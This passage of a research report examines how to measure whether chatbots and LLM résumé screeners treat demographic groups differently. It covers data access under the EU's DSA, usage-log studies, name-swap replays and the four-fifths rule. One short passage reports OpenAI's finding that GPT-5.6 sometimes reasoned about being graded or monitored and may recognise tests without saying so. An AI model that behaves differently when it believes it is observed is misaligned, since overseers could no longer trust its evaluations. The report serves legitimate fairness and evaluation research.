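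*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how vetted researchers can get data from companies. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The regulator decides whether the company must send them the data or let them work in a secure computing environment. Researchers can ask for user profiles, records of what individual users saw and did, and the results of company tests comparing different versions of a feature. A company cannot refuse simply because the data are commercially valuable.

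This could give researchers much more than the totals in Anthropic's pilot. With individual records, they could check whether software had mislabeled the people who got bad replies. But a company can object that the data do not exist, so researchers could not use the law to get users' race from OpenAI if it never recorded it.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users there. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that the classification may leave most conversations outside the law. The law should cover a request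 to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. By the same reasoning, researchers might get records of searches for job openings but not of requests for help with a cover letter.

The European Commission and Ireland's media regulator can demand data without a researcher's request to check whether OpenAI is complying, and the company must undergo an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

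### Court orders and donated conversations

In the United States, outsiders have gained access to ChatGPT logs through a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 a federal magistrate judge temporarily required the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That November, she ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' side 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

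The order shows that a court can make a company hand over more chats than most researchers could get by asking. These logs are much less useful for a fairness study, however, because confidentiality rules restrict who may use them and for what purpose, and removing names takes away one of the main signs of a user's group. People who sue an employer for discrimination could ask for more useful records, such as the scores a screening system gave each applicant.

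Researchers can get logs without going through the courts or the company if users donate their own data. Karnam and colleagues built a website that showed people how to request their ChatGPT history under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and then upload it. They did not collect the file containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. Because the conversations themselves could still identify someone, the researchers kept them on secure servers and promised to delete them within three years of the project's end. They paid participants $5 for the conversations and $2 for completing a survey.

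Donors may differ from other users, but researchers can avoid small counts by deliberately recruiting people from a small group and reading every conversation they donate. Karnam and colleagues' donors had about 460 conversations each, so 22 similar people would supply about 10,000, as many as the small group contributed to the million chats in the earlier example. Ten harmful replies from only 22 people would still be weak evidence about the whole group. At the same rate, researchers could expect about 138 such replies from 300 donors.

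### Access for outside audits

A name-swap audit avoids most of these privacy problems because its applicants or users are invented. But the auditor usually has to accept the company's terms of service, which may forbid using fake accounts or collecting replies automatically. The company can close the account of anyone who breaks these terms.

In the United States, breaking a website's terms of service is probably not a crime in itself. Researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination with fake profiles brought a case, Sandvig v. Barr, and in 2020 a federal court concluded that merely breaking a site's terms did not violate the main federal law against computer hacking. The ruling does not stop a company from banning an auditor or suing for breach of contract.

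An audit can also test a different system from the one ordinary users see. Auditors often use an API instead of the company's chat app because it lets them send thousands of prompts cheaply. The app may add hidden instructions, search the web or draw on a user's earlier conversations, and any of these could change how the model responds to a name. Harvey and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Amazon's shopping chatbot itself.

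Outsiders usually cannot query an employer's résumé screener. They can test the model behind it, but they have to guess the employer's instructions and settings. A wrong guess can matter a great deal, since Young and Matthews got quite different recommendations from two setups of the same model. To find out how an employer's own system treats applicants, an auditor needs access from the employer or its supplier.

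## What usage logs have shown about language models

Researchers have learned a good deal from usage logs about what people ask chatbots to do, but much less about whether chatbots serve some groups worse than others.

### What people use chatbots for

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a website for small paid jobs, and asked for their age and gender. A language model sorted the 202,590 conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Personal use was the largest category in every country, from 55 percent of conversations in Nigeria and Pakistan to 64 percent in Brazil. The share of coursework conversations differed between women and men.

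| Country | Women's conversations about coursework | Men's conversations about coursework |
|---|---|---|
| India | 26% | 18% |
| Pakistan | 33% | 21% |
| Nigeria | 25% | 20% |
| Brazil | 12% | 23% |

The gaps in Pakistan and Brazil were larger than India's, but only India's remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The number of people matters more than the number of conversations, because one student can contribute hundreds of conversations about homework. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore measured uncertainty by resampling people rather than conversations. Only 50 of the participants in Pakistan were women.

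Topics varied by country too. Health accounted for about 17 percent of conversations in Brazil and 10 percent in India, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan. Some of this variation may reflect who does paid online work in each country. The median age of participants was 24 in Pakistan and 32 in Brazil. About three quarters of participants in India and Pakistan were men, compared with 45 percent in Brazil.

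In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) covered far more countries. They analyzed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They included at most 250 users per country and left out anyone with fewer than five conversations.

Schoolwork was a more common main use in poorer countries, and leisure in richer ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation with income per person was −0.64 for schoolwork and 0.69 for leisure. Anthropic also found more coursework in lower-income countries when it analyzed a million Claude conversations for its January 2026 Economic Index report. Daepp and Slaughter suggest three possible reasons: students may adopt chatbots first, people who can afford a paid competitor may use it for their work, or people in different countries may need different things.

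### Why so many people write in English

Daepp and Slaughter also compared the language of the conversations with rough estimates of how many people in each country know English. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally lower than the share of the population who knew it. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, English was overrepresented.

Models performed poorly in most of the languages that people avoided. On MMLU-ProX, which gives models the same exam questions in many languages, the average score was about 65 percent for European and American languages, 58 percent for Asian and Oceanian languages, and 41 percent for African languages. Languages in which models scored below about 65 percent generally appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, even when they had as many speakers as Arabic. Above that score, use rose with performance.

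People may have switched to English because Copilot worked badly in their own language, but the study cannot establish this. Early adopters are probably better educated than their neighbors and more likely to know English. Many of them used Copilot for schoolwork, and many schools in Africa and Asia teach in English. Models have improved in other languages since 2024, so the pattern may have changed.

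If bad service did cause the switch, a comparison of replies could easily miss it. Suppose a Yoruba speaker gets a useless answer in Yoruba and writes in English from then on. The log will contain one bad reply in Yoruba and perhaps hundreds of adequate ones in English. A researcher who controls for language by comparing only English conversations will leave out the failure that caused the switch, which is another case of post-treatment bias. The switch may also lead to worse answers, since Zhou and colleagues found that less fluent English tends to get lower-scoring replies.

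### How different uses create different success rates

Groups that use a chatbot for different tasks can get different outcomes even when it treats everyone alike. In Anthropic's January report, Claude judged that it had succeeded in 61 percent of conversations about software development and 78 percent of those about managing everyday life. A group that asks more often about software could therefore seem to get worse service. Among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Brazilian participants, programming took up a significantly larger share of men's conversations than of women's.

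Anthropic's report also includes a relationship whose direction depends on whether one compares countries or US states. Claude succeeded less often in countries where users' prompts took more years of schooling to understand, but more often in US states where they did. The relationship across states was no longer significant after Anthropic controlled for other features of the conversations. Anthropic suggests that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks.

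Language and purpose are also hard to separate. Among the Indian ChatGPT users, 89 percent of conversations in which people gave the chatbot a task were in English, compared with 69 percent of those in which they expressed feelings or reflections. Most of this difference came from the topics people discussed. A study comparing replies in English and Hindi would therefore partly compare programming help with talk about personal problems. The exact figures are uncertain because a human reader agreed with only 35 percent of the "expressing" labels that the researchers checked.

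### Failures that users do not report

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined how often chatbots fail without any complaint from the user. Three language models labeled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat for signs of trouble, such as a frustrated user or a chatbot admitting a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 then used these labels to classify whether each conversation had failed and whether the user had given any sign of the failure.

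Claude found a failure in 63 percent of the conversations. Of these failures, 79 percent were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem, 12 percent were visible, and 9 percent were mixed. Common invisible failures included answering a different question from the one the user meant and giving a wrong answer so confidently that the user accepted it.

The 79 percent figure partly reflects how short the conversations were. In most of them, the user sent only one message and wrote nothing after the reply. In longer conversations, about half the failures were invisible. The most common failure was an abrupt ending, which can also mean the user got what they wanted. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94 percent of the conversations when they applied the same method, but both could have made the same mistakes.

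Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 single messages from the log. The failure rate fell from about 42 percent to less than 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The second result is weak evidence of how users behave, because no user saw the new answers.

Even if only half of failures are invisible, a company that counts complaints will miss a great many. A comparison between groups has a further problem, because some groups may complain more readily than others. If users complain only about real failures, then:

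complaint rate = failure rate × share of failures that users complain about

Suppose a chatbot fails on 10 percent of group A's requests and 15 percent of group B's. If A complains after 30 percent of failures and B after 12 percent, complaints follow 3.0 percent of A's requests and 1.8 percent of B's, so B seems more satisfied despite getting worse service.

The subject of a conversation could produce such a difference. Of the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures, probably because programmers can test an answer and know when it is wrong. A group that asks more about programming may therefore complain about more of the failures it encounters.

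A detector built for English could miss dissatisfaction in other languages. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, comparing a message with the user's previous one helped several programs detect dissatisfaction in English but did not clearly help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. The evidence is thin, with only 20 Polish, 6 Spanish and 26 Japanese conversations.

### Comparisons of how models treat different groups

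Few log studies compare how language models treat different groups, and none of the main ones gives a firm estimate of a gap by race or sex. The Bing audit compared groups, but it studied a search engine. Kireyev's refusal study measured how users reacted to refusals but did not measure which groups received them.

Chu and colleagues analyzed four weeks of conversations between 110 study participants and a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1. They found one difference between women and men. When users expressed a belief about themselves or the world, the chatbot agreed with women more often than with men, by an estimated 19 percentage points. They treat this finding as exploratory. They tested 518 differences between groups of users, and the only five that passed their strictest correction concerned the content of conversations. The women and men may also have expressed different beliefs, some of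 which deserved more agreement than others.

Anthropic's January report shows that people who write in simpler language tend to get simpler replies. Across 117 countries, the correlation between the years of schooling needed to understand users' prompts and those needed to understand Claude's replies was 0.925. Simpler replies may help some readers and deprive others of useful detail. Part of the correlation must come from the subject, since a question about tax law calls for difficult words in both prompt and reply. Claude also made both ratings. Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that wording matters too. When they varied the fluency of real requests, the models mirrored the prompts' vocabulary and rhetorical quality but not their spelling mistakes.

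A later report from Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to get successful responses. Anthropic attributes this to people learning to use Claude better. But users whom Claude served badly may also have left before becoming experienced.

Such comparisons are scarce because public logs do not record race or sex, and companies release only limited results from their own logs. For example, Anthropic leaves out any combination of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 users. Refusals are also so rare in ordinary use that comparing refusal rates requires thousands of replies to each group.

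Researchers often avoid comparing languages, though this should be easier because the language is evident from the text. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) used only English prompts from WildChat, to keep differences in language and culture from confounding the results. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) compared up to 5,000 WildChat conversations in each of eight languages, but it measured how closely users and chatbots matched each other's style, not the quality of the answers. A fair comparison of quality would also need a grader that is equally reliable in every language.

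Researchers more often use tests, in which they can ask the same question in every language. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) used 20 requests for advice based on questions in WildChat. A language model graded the answers and rated every tested model's English answers highest. *HealMed* (2026) compared refusals on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0 percent of the questions in Zulu, 1.5 percent in Swahili and none in English. With about 400 answers per language, that is only eight refusals in Zulu and six in Swahili. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent of questions overall.

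Tests with human participants can also reveal gaps that would not show up in public logs, because those logs record neither a user's dialect nor whether the AI completed the task. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) measured how often an AI agent completed retail tasks for people in the United States. Among participants aged 35 to 54, it succeeded nearly 12 percentage points less often for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of standard American English. Among those aged 55 or older, the gap was 19 points.

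### How common a problem is in real use

Only logs can directly show prevalence, which is how often a problem occurs among all real responses. The share of bad answers in an audit depends on which test prompts the auditor chose, and auditors often choose prompts that seem likely to cause trouble.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports results from both test prompts and real use. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A language model graded the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as its own or covering only one side. OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted questions but moderate bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones. When OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, it estimated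 that less than 0.01 percent of all responses showed signs of political bias.

The two results are compatible, because most people do not ask ChatGPT charged political questions. OpenAI itself says that the low rate partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are. If biased answers occur only in reply to such questions, then:

rate among all responses = share of responses to slanted questions × rate among those responses

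OpenAI did not report the share of slanted questions, and the same overall rate is consistent with very different rates among them.

| Share of responses to slanted questions | Highest rate of bias among them that fits an overall rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50% |

Even a tiny share of ChatGPT's replies can be a large number. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to a figure that Potts and Sudhof cite. If each message got one reply, 0.01 percent of replies would be 260,000 a day.

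Outsiders cannot check the estimate because only OpenAI has the traffic. The result also depends on how well OpenAI's model grades answers and on the score at which an answer counts as biased. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

The estimate measures political slant. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT treats some groups of users worse than others, because OpenAI varied the political views in the questions and not the identity of the person asking. A company could estimate how common harmful stereotypes are in a similar way, but it should report a separate rate for each group and each kind of request. A single rate for all responses would understate how often stereotypes appear in stories, where OpenAI's name study found them, because it would also count responses to coding and arithmetic requests.

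## Replaying real conversations with the user's identity changed

A replay applies a name-swap audit to real user requests from a log, and researchers choose the name that the model sees.

Eloundou and colleagues replayed ChatGPT requests for their study of first-person fairness, published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They covered 66 tasks in nine domains and used names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. They tested six OpenAI models from 2024, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the results may not hold for current models.

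### How the replay worked

ChatGPT can remember a user's name from one conversation to the next, unless the user has turned off its memory. The model then receives the stored name along with each new message. The researchers could therefore change the name without touching anything the user had written:

1. They took the first message of a real conversation.
2. They sent it to the model with a stored name such as John, and again with a name such as Amanda.
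3. They collected repeated responses, because a model's answers also vary by chance.
4. They had another language model, GPT-4o, grade and compare the responses.

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the grader also protected users' privacy by analyzing the real chats and sharing only the overall trends with the research team.

The replay estimates the average cue effect over real requests instead of cases an auditor invented. Every request gets both kinds of name, so differences in topic or difficulty cannot create a gap.

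The requests also keep their real proportions, which can greatly change the result. Suppose a model produces harmful stereotypes in 0.8 percent of its creative writing and 0.05 percent of its other responses. Hicke and Tomlinson found that creative writing made up 3.5 percent of usage in Copilot and 21.6 percent in WildChat. At those shares, the model's overall rate would be about 0.08 percent in Copilot and 0.21 percent in WildChat.

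### Quality, stereotypes and other differences

The grader rated the quality of the responses, including their accuracy, but such ratings can miss a stereotype. If Amanda and John both ask for career ideas, and the model suggests nursing to her and engineering to him, each answer may be good on its own, and the stereotype is visible only when someone compares the two.

The grader therefore also looked at pairs of responses to the same message and judged whether the difference between them fit a harmful stereotype. As a third measure, Eloundou and colleagues had it describe how the responses to each group tended to differ, and they call these descriptions axes of difference. An axis might be how simple the language is or how much detail the answer contains. This method can find differences that nobody thought to look for, but someone still has to check that the described feature really is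 more common in one group's responses.

### Why the stereotype rate subtracts reverse stereotypes

A model that ignores names will still sometimes suggest nursing to Amanda and engineering to John, because its answers vary. It will suggest the reverse about as often. Counting only the first kind of pair would make this model look biased.

The grader did not know which response had gone to which name. It judged whether giving one response to women and the other to men would be a harmful stereotype, and whether the opposite arrangement would be. The researchers could then calculate:

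net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that fit the reverse

The table shows two invented models, each tested on 10,000 pairs of responses.

| | Model that ignores names | Model that reacts to names |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that fit a harmful stereotype | 30 | 42 |
| Pairs that fit the reverse | 30 | 27 |
| Difference | 0 | 15 |
| Net stereotype rate | 0% | 0.15% |

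Without the subtraction, the first model would have a stereotype rate of 0.30 percent even though names had no effect on it. McNemar's test uses the same idea.

Such small rates require a lot of data. In the second column, the difference of 15 has a standard error of about √(42 + 27), or 8.3, so 10,000 pairs are not enough to rule out chance. With a million pairs and the same rates, the difference would be 1,500 and its standard error only 83. OpenAI says it studied millions of requests because stereotypes are rare.

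The subtraction can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose a model suggests cooking videos to women more often than to men, but also steers women toward engineering. The name affects both answers, yet the net rate across the two tasks could be zero. Eloundou and colleagues also calculated separate rates for each task, which would reveal both effects.

### What the replay found

Names made no significant difference to the quality of responses. The models were equally accurate for each group and invented facts equally often.

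Across a random sample of English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent. OpenAI also reports that less than 1 percent of the differences caused by changing the name reflected a harmful stereotype, but this figure excludes responses that the name did not affect.

The rate reached about 1 percent in some domains for older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates, and the newer models stayed below 1 percent on every task. "Write a story" had the highest rate of any prompt tested.

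Not every difference in the stories was harmful. Users with female-sounding names more often got stories with female protagonists, which some people would welcome and others would not. The stereotype rate therefore depends on both how the model writes and what the grader classifies as harmful.

### How well the grader agreed with people

The researchers tested the grader by comparing its answers with those of human raters on the same pairs of responses to public chats. Its answers matched the raters' more than 90 percent of the time for gender stereotypes, but less often for racial and ethnic stereotypes.

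A high rate of agreement between the grader and human raters means little if few pairs in the sample contain stereotypes. If only 5 percent did, a grader that never found any would still agree with the raters 95 percent of the time. Reporting agreement separately for the pairs that the raters consider stereotyped is more informative.

If the grader sometimes flags harmless differences at random, about half of these false alarms will fit a stereotype and half the reverse, so they cancel out in the net rate. But a grader that misses half of the real stereotypes and half of the real reverse cases will report only half of the true net rate.

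The grader's errors matter most for race. GPT-4o, the grader, found fewer harmful racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, but it may have been worse at recognizing the racial ones. It could also miss stereotypes that the models it graded produce, since OpenAI trained them all. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs a better definition of a harmful stereotype and a more accurate grader.

### Models before and after post-training

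Because they worked at OpenAI, Eloundou and colleagues could also test unreleased versions of the models. They found that harmful gender stereotypes were 3 to 12 times less common after post-training than before.

The replay is direct evidence that post-training can greatly change how a model responds to names. But post-training may affect stereotypes in stories differently from scores for job applicants, so the replay does not show that it caused the advantages for women in hiring audits, as Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues suspected.

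### Later tests of newer models

OpenAI made the method part of its standard tests and has used a modified version on newer models. In April 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on more than 600 prompts that had often led GPT-4o-mini to give biased answers. In each conversation, the user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o grades the responses for harmful stereotypes. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1, and its result was within the confidence intervals for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI used the same test for GPT-5.6.

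This version is easier to repeat than a replay of millions of messages, but it gives a less reliable estimate of how often stereotypes occur. OpenAI chose prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and it divides each model's score by ten to estimate the rate in normal use, so a score of 2 percent would become an estimate of 0.2 percent. The calculation assumes that the hard prompts are ten times as difficult for every model.

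The test prompts are ones on which GPT-4o-mini did badly, and a newer model may do well on those and badly on others. If a new model rarely stereotypes people in fairy tales but often does so in career advice, a test with many fairy tales will make it look fairer than it is. A company can check for this by replaying a fresh random sample of requests for each new model.

### What a replay leaves out

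Because Eloundou and colleagues replayed only first messages, they could not measure unfair treatment that builds up over a conversation. Suppose a chatbot gives Amanda a slightly simpler explanation than it gives John, she asks a simpler follow-up question, and the next answer is simpler still. The replay would measure only the first difference. Researchers could continue the conversation with a program that imitates the user, but they would be studying the program's reactions rather than a person's.

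A replay also keeps the same wording under every name, so it cannot measure the effects of differences in how groups write or what they ask. Suppose 6 percent of replies to women and 4 percent of replies to men contain errors. Researchers replay the women's requests with men's names, and the error rate falls from 6 to 5.9 percent. The name then explains 0.1 points of the 2-point disparity, and the other 1.9 points come from the requests. Researchers cannot tell from the replay whether women asked harder questions or the model gave worse answers to a writing style more common among women.

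The wording of a message can also conflict with the new name. If someone writes "I'm pregnant", a stored name of John will not make the model treat the writer as a typical man. Messages like this may make a name's effect look smaller than it is for messages that reveal nothing about the writer. A name also cannot affect replies to people who never gave one, and OpenAI notes that not everyone does.

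Outside researchers cannot repeat the main study because they do not have the private chats. But OpenAI published the system messages (the background instructions that tell the model about the user), so they can run similar tests with invented users. They could also replay a public log such as WildChat, although its users are unusual.

Real requests have an advantage over invented ones regardless of topic, because a model is less likely to identify a prompt as a test if it looks like ordinary use. For its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched the model's written reasoning for signs of reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored. These signs were very rare in simulations of ordinary ChatGPT and coding traffic, but significantly more common in some other tests, particularly those with impossible coding tasks. OpenAI was not testing fairness here, and a model might recognize a test without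 writing about it, but the results are a good reason to expect replayed messages to give a more natural picture of the model's behavior than identical résumés would.

### Putting a real conversation before a fixed question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, asked the same question after different real conversations. The model could then react to how people write, which a name swap does not vary.

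The conversations came from PRISM, a public dataset of 8,011 chats between 1,396 people and 21 language models. Participants had stated their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics, so the researchers did not need proxy labels. They placed every conversation before each of 534 questions, making about 4.3 million prompts per model. They tested two open models, a version of Llama3 with 70 billion parameters and a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion.

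The questions included whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache, whether an employer may track a worker's phone, and what starting salary to request. Each needed an answer that did not depend on who was asking, and a doctor reviewed the medical questions to check this. The models answered with yes, no or a dollar figure, and for the yes-or-no questions the researchers recorded the probability of each answer.

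Kearney and colleagues measured sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a model's answers differed significantly between two groups. Bias is a consistent tendency across the questions on a subject, such as telling one group to see a doctor more often. A model can be sensitive without being biased if it favors one group on some questions and the other group on the rest.

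In some subjects, both models were sensitive on more than half of the questions when the researchers compared Black users with white users or women with men. The table shows the main biases.

| Subject | Compared with white users | Compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Both models suggested less to users who were not white | Llama3 suggested more to women, and Qwen3 more to non-binary users |
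| Medicine | Both tended to recommend care more often to users who were not white, but less often to those of mixed ethnicity | Qwen3 recommended care less often to non-binary users |
| Law | Qwen3 gave more favorable answers to Black users and less favorable ones to users of mixed ethnicity | Llama3 gave more favorable answers to women and non-binary users |
| Government benefits | Less consistent than the differences by gender | Both were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified |
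| Political facts | Both gave more liberal answers to Hispanic users and more conservative ones to Black users | Both gave more liberal answers to women and non-binary users |

The models were also less likely to recommend a doctor to older people than to younger people with the same symptoms, and they suggested lower starting salaries to older people.

Most average effects were small. The largest salary difference by race or gender was just over $400 a year, less than 1 percent of a $50,000 salary. The other average effects of race and gender were mostly below 0.1 in log odds, which would move a 50 percent chance of "yes" to at most 52.5 percent. Because each question was tested with 8,011 conversations, even small differences can be statistically significant, so a high sensitivity score does not mean the answers changed much.

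The choice of questions probably raised the sensitivity scores as well. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues selected the versions of each question that left the model most uncertain. That is a sensible way to test whether earlier conversations can affect an answer, but it makes the scores overstate how often this would happen with ordinary questions, many of which are easier.

About 5 percent of questions would count as sensitive by chance at the threshold the researchers used. A share above 50 percent is far higher, but the questions were not independent tests. Every question followed conversations from the same people, so one unusual feature of a group's conversations could affect the answers to many questions. This is a particular concern for the results on non-binary users, who were a very small part of the dataset.

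### What differs between the conversations besides identity

Replaying a message with another name changes only the name, but replacing a woman's conversation with a man's may also change the topic, opinions, spelling, length and the earlier chatbot's replies, which the tested model also reads. The researchers assigned the conversations to questions, but nobody assigned the participants' identities or told them exactly what to discuss. Topic is therefore confounded with identity again, even though the final question is the same for everyone.

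In PRISM's three types of conversation, participants discussed anything they liked, their values, or something controversial. Kearney and colleagues controlled for conversation type, along with age and gender when they compared ethnic groups. But two conversations about something controversial can cover very different topics. If older participants more often defended conservative positions, a model that gave them conservative answers might be agreeing with their stated opinions, and might do the same for a young person who held those opinions.

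The comparison of Black and white users does not separate ethnicity from geography. Most of the Black participants in PRISM were from Africa, most of the participants from Africa were Black, and the analysis of ethnicity did not control for where people were born or lived. The models could therefore have suggested lower salaries because of signs that the user was African, such as a mention of Lagos, rather than signs that the user was Black. The results may not apply to Black Americans, even though the questions were about American jobs, laws and benefits.

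Some participants may also have stated their identity outright. Kearney and colleagues did not separate those conversations from ones in which the only clues were subtle word choices. The mixture is appropriate for measuring bias in real conversations, as they wanted to do, because people do sometimes say who they are. But it leaves open how much of the effect comes from writing style, even though the title emphasizes how people talk.

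Llama3 and Qwen3 often favored the same groups. Across demographic groups, the correlation between their biases was 0.68 for medicine and 0.81 for political facts, though it was −0.52 for law. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because both models responded to the same conversations. If one group's chats happened to mention illness more often, both models might recommend a doctor more often to that group, and the agreement would not show how they treat the group in general.

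The design can still reveal a problem a name replay would miss. If a chatbot gives a worse answer after a conversation with misspelled words, people who write that way will get worse answers whatever name it has stored for them. This may happen even if the model hasn't guessed who they are. It may be one reason Tonneau and colleagues found that names and earlier conversations often lead to different conclusions about the same group.

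Researchers could narrow down the cause by changing one part of the conversation at a time. They could delete statements of identity, compare only conversations on the same topic, or correct only the spelling. They should also vary the wording of the final question. Kearney and colleagues used the same wording for everyone and acknowledge that real users would phrase it in their own ways, giving the model another clue to their identity. They also note that people may not change the subject as abruptly as in these prompts. Someone chatting about religion might not suddenly ask about a sore throat, and a model might give the earlier messages more weight when they are relevant to the question.

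## Hiring: selection rates and name swaps on the same applications

An employer that screens job applicants with a language model can review whom the model selected and can also run the same applications through the model again under different names. The two checks can lead to opposite conclusions even when both are done correctly.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure of a disparity in hiring is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that does best. If a screener selects 30 percent of one group and 21 percent of another, then:

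impact ratio = 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies have traditionally treated a selection-rate ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination and that the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

Suppose two screeners choose among applicants for teaching jobs, and neither selects anyone without a teaching certificate.

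| | Screener that ignores names | Screener that reacts to names |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A with a certificate | 50% | 50% |
| Share of group B with a certificate | 35% | 60% |
| Selected among A's certified applicants | 60% | 60% |
| Selected among B's certified applicants | 60% | 50% |
| Overall selection rate, A | 30% | 30% |
| Overall selection rate, B | 21% | 30% |
| Impact ratio for B | 0.70 | 1.00 |

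The screener that ignores names fails the four-fifths rule but would pass a name-swap audit, because its whole gap in selection rates comes from certificates. Whether that gap is fair depends on whether teachers in these jobs need the certificate. The other screener has a perfect impact ratio even though a name from group B lowers a certified applicant's chance of selection by 10 percentage points, because group B's stronger qualifications offset the penalty.

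The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A screener that passes 96 percent of group A and 90 percent of group B has a ratio of 0.94, although it rejects group B two and a half times as often as group A.

### Testing 801 teaching applications both ways

Gaebler and colleagues used both methods in their 2024 study of teaching applications. Through a public records request, they obtained 1,373 applications to a large Texas school district, and they kept the 801 that included a résumé and a recorded video interview. Of these applicants, 67 percent were women, 45 percent were Black, 39 percent were white and 10 percent were Hispanic.

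The researchers built their own screener because, as far as they knew, the district did not use an algorithm to judge applicants. They gave GPT-3.5 the job requirements and each applicant's résumé and interview transcript. The model summarized the applicant's qualifications and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

The researchers first compared selection rates by race and gender, which they judged from the videos because the applicants had not stated either. Which racial group had the higher selection rate depended on the rating required for selection.

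| Rating needed | Women and men | Black and Hispanic applicants compared with white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Model selected women more often | Model selected them more often |
| 4 or higher | Nearly equal | Model selected them less often |
| 3 or higher | Nearly equal | Nearly equal |

These gaps were imprecise because there were only about 80 Hispanic applicants. If a quarter of them had received a 5, the 95 percent interval for that share would have run from about 16 to 35 percent. Even an exact figure would not have shown whether the model favored a group or the group had better applicants.

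To separate those explanations, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, pronouns and titles, using 20 full names per group chosen with the help of North Carolina voter records. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random. When asked to identify the invented applicants' race and gender, the models gave the intended answer more than 90 percent of the time in most cases. A finding of no difference between groups would therefore have been hard to attribute to the models missing these cues.

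The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, and Mistral's gave non-white applicants a smaller advantage than the others did. GPT-3.5 kept favoring women and non-white applicants when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews or told it to follow the EEOC's guidelines. It also did so when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, which suggests that it wasn't just choosing teachers to suit a diverse district.

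At a cutoff of 4, GPT-3.5 selected white applicants more often, but it gave the same applications higher average ratings under non-white names. An auditor who saw only the selection rates might have suspected a penalty for Black and Hispanic names, although the name swap pointed to a small advantage.

Gaebler and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps by removing names, pronouns and other clear signs of identity from the real applications, but the impact ratios barely changed. This would be expected if names had a small effect compared with everything else in the applications. But it does not show that the remaining gaps came from qualifications alone, because a classifier could still infer race and gender from what was left. The researchers did not test whether GPT-3.5 used the same clues.

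The name-swap experiment could not have detected a penalty for attending a historically Black college, because every applicant had a degree from one of the same three universities. For reasons like this, Gaebler and colleagues say such experiments are typically a conservative measure of disparate impact.

These models are now old. In the larger audit by Gao and colleagues, most models released after 2023 favored Black names slightly or showed no clear difference. That finding is weak evidence about selection rates among real applicants, and newer evidence on those rates comes mainly from companies with a stake in the result.

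### General models and a commercial screener

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general language models with Match Score, a model built for hiring. All four researchers worked for Eightfold, the hiring software company that makes Match Score.

The study used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Candidates had stated their race or gender, so the researchers did not have to rely on proxy labels. The company's software removed names, locations and contact details before any model read a résumé. Each model then scored how well the candidate fit the job, and the researchers counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above that model's median.

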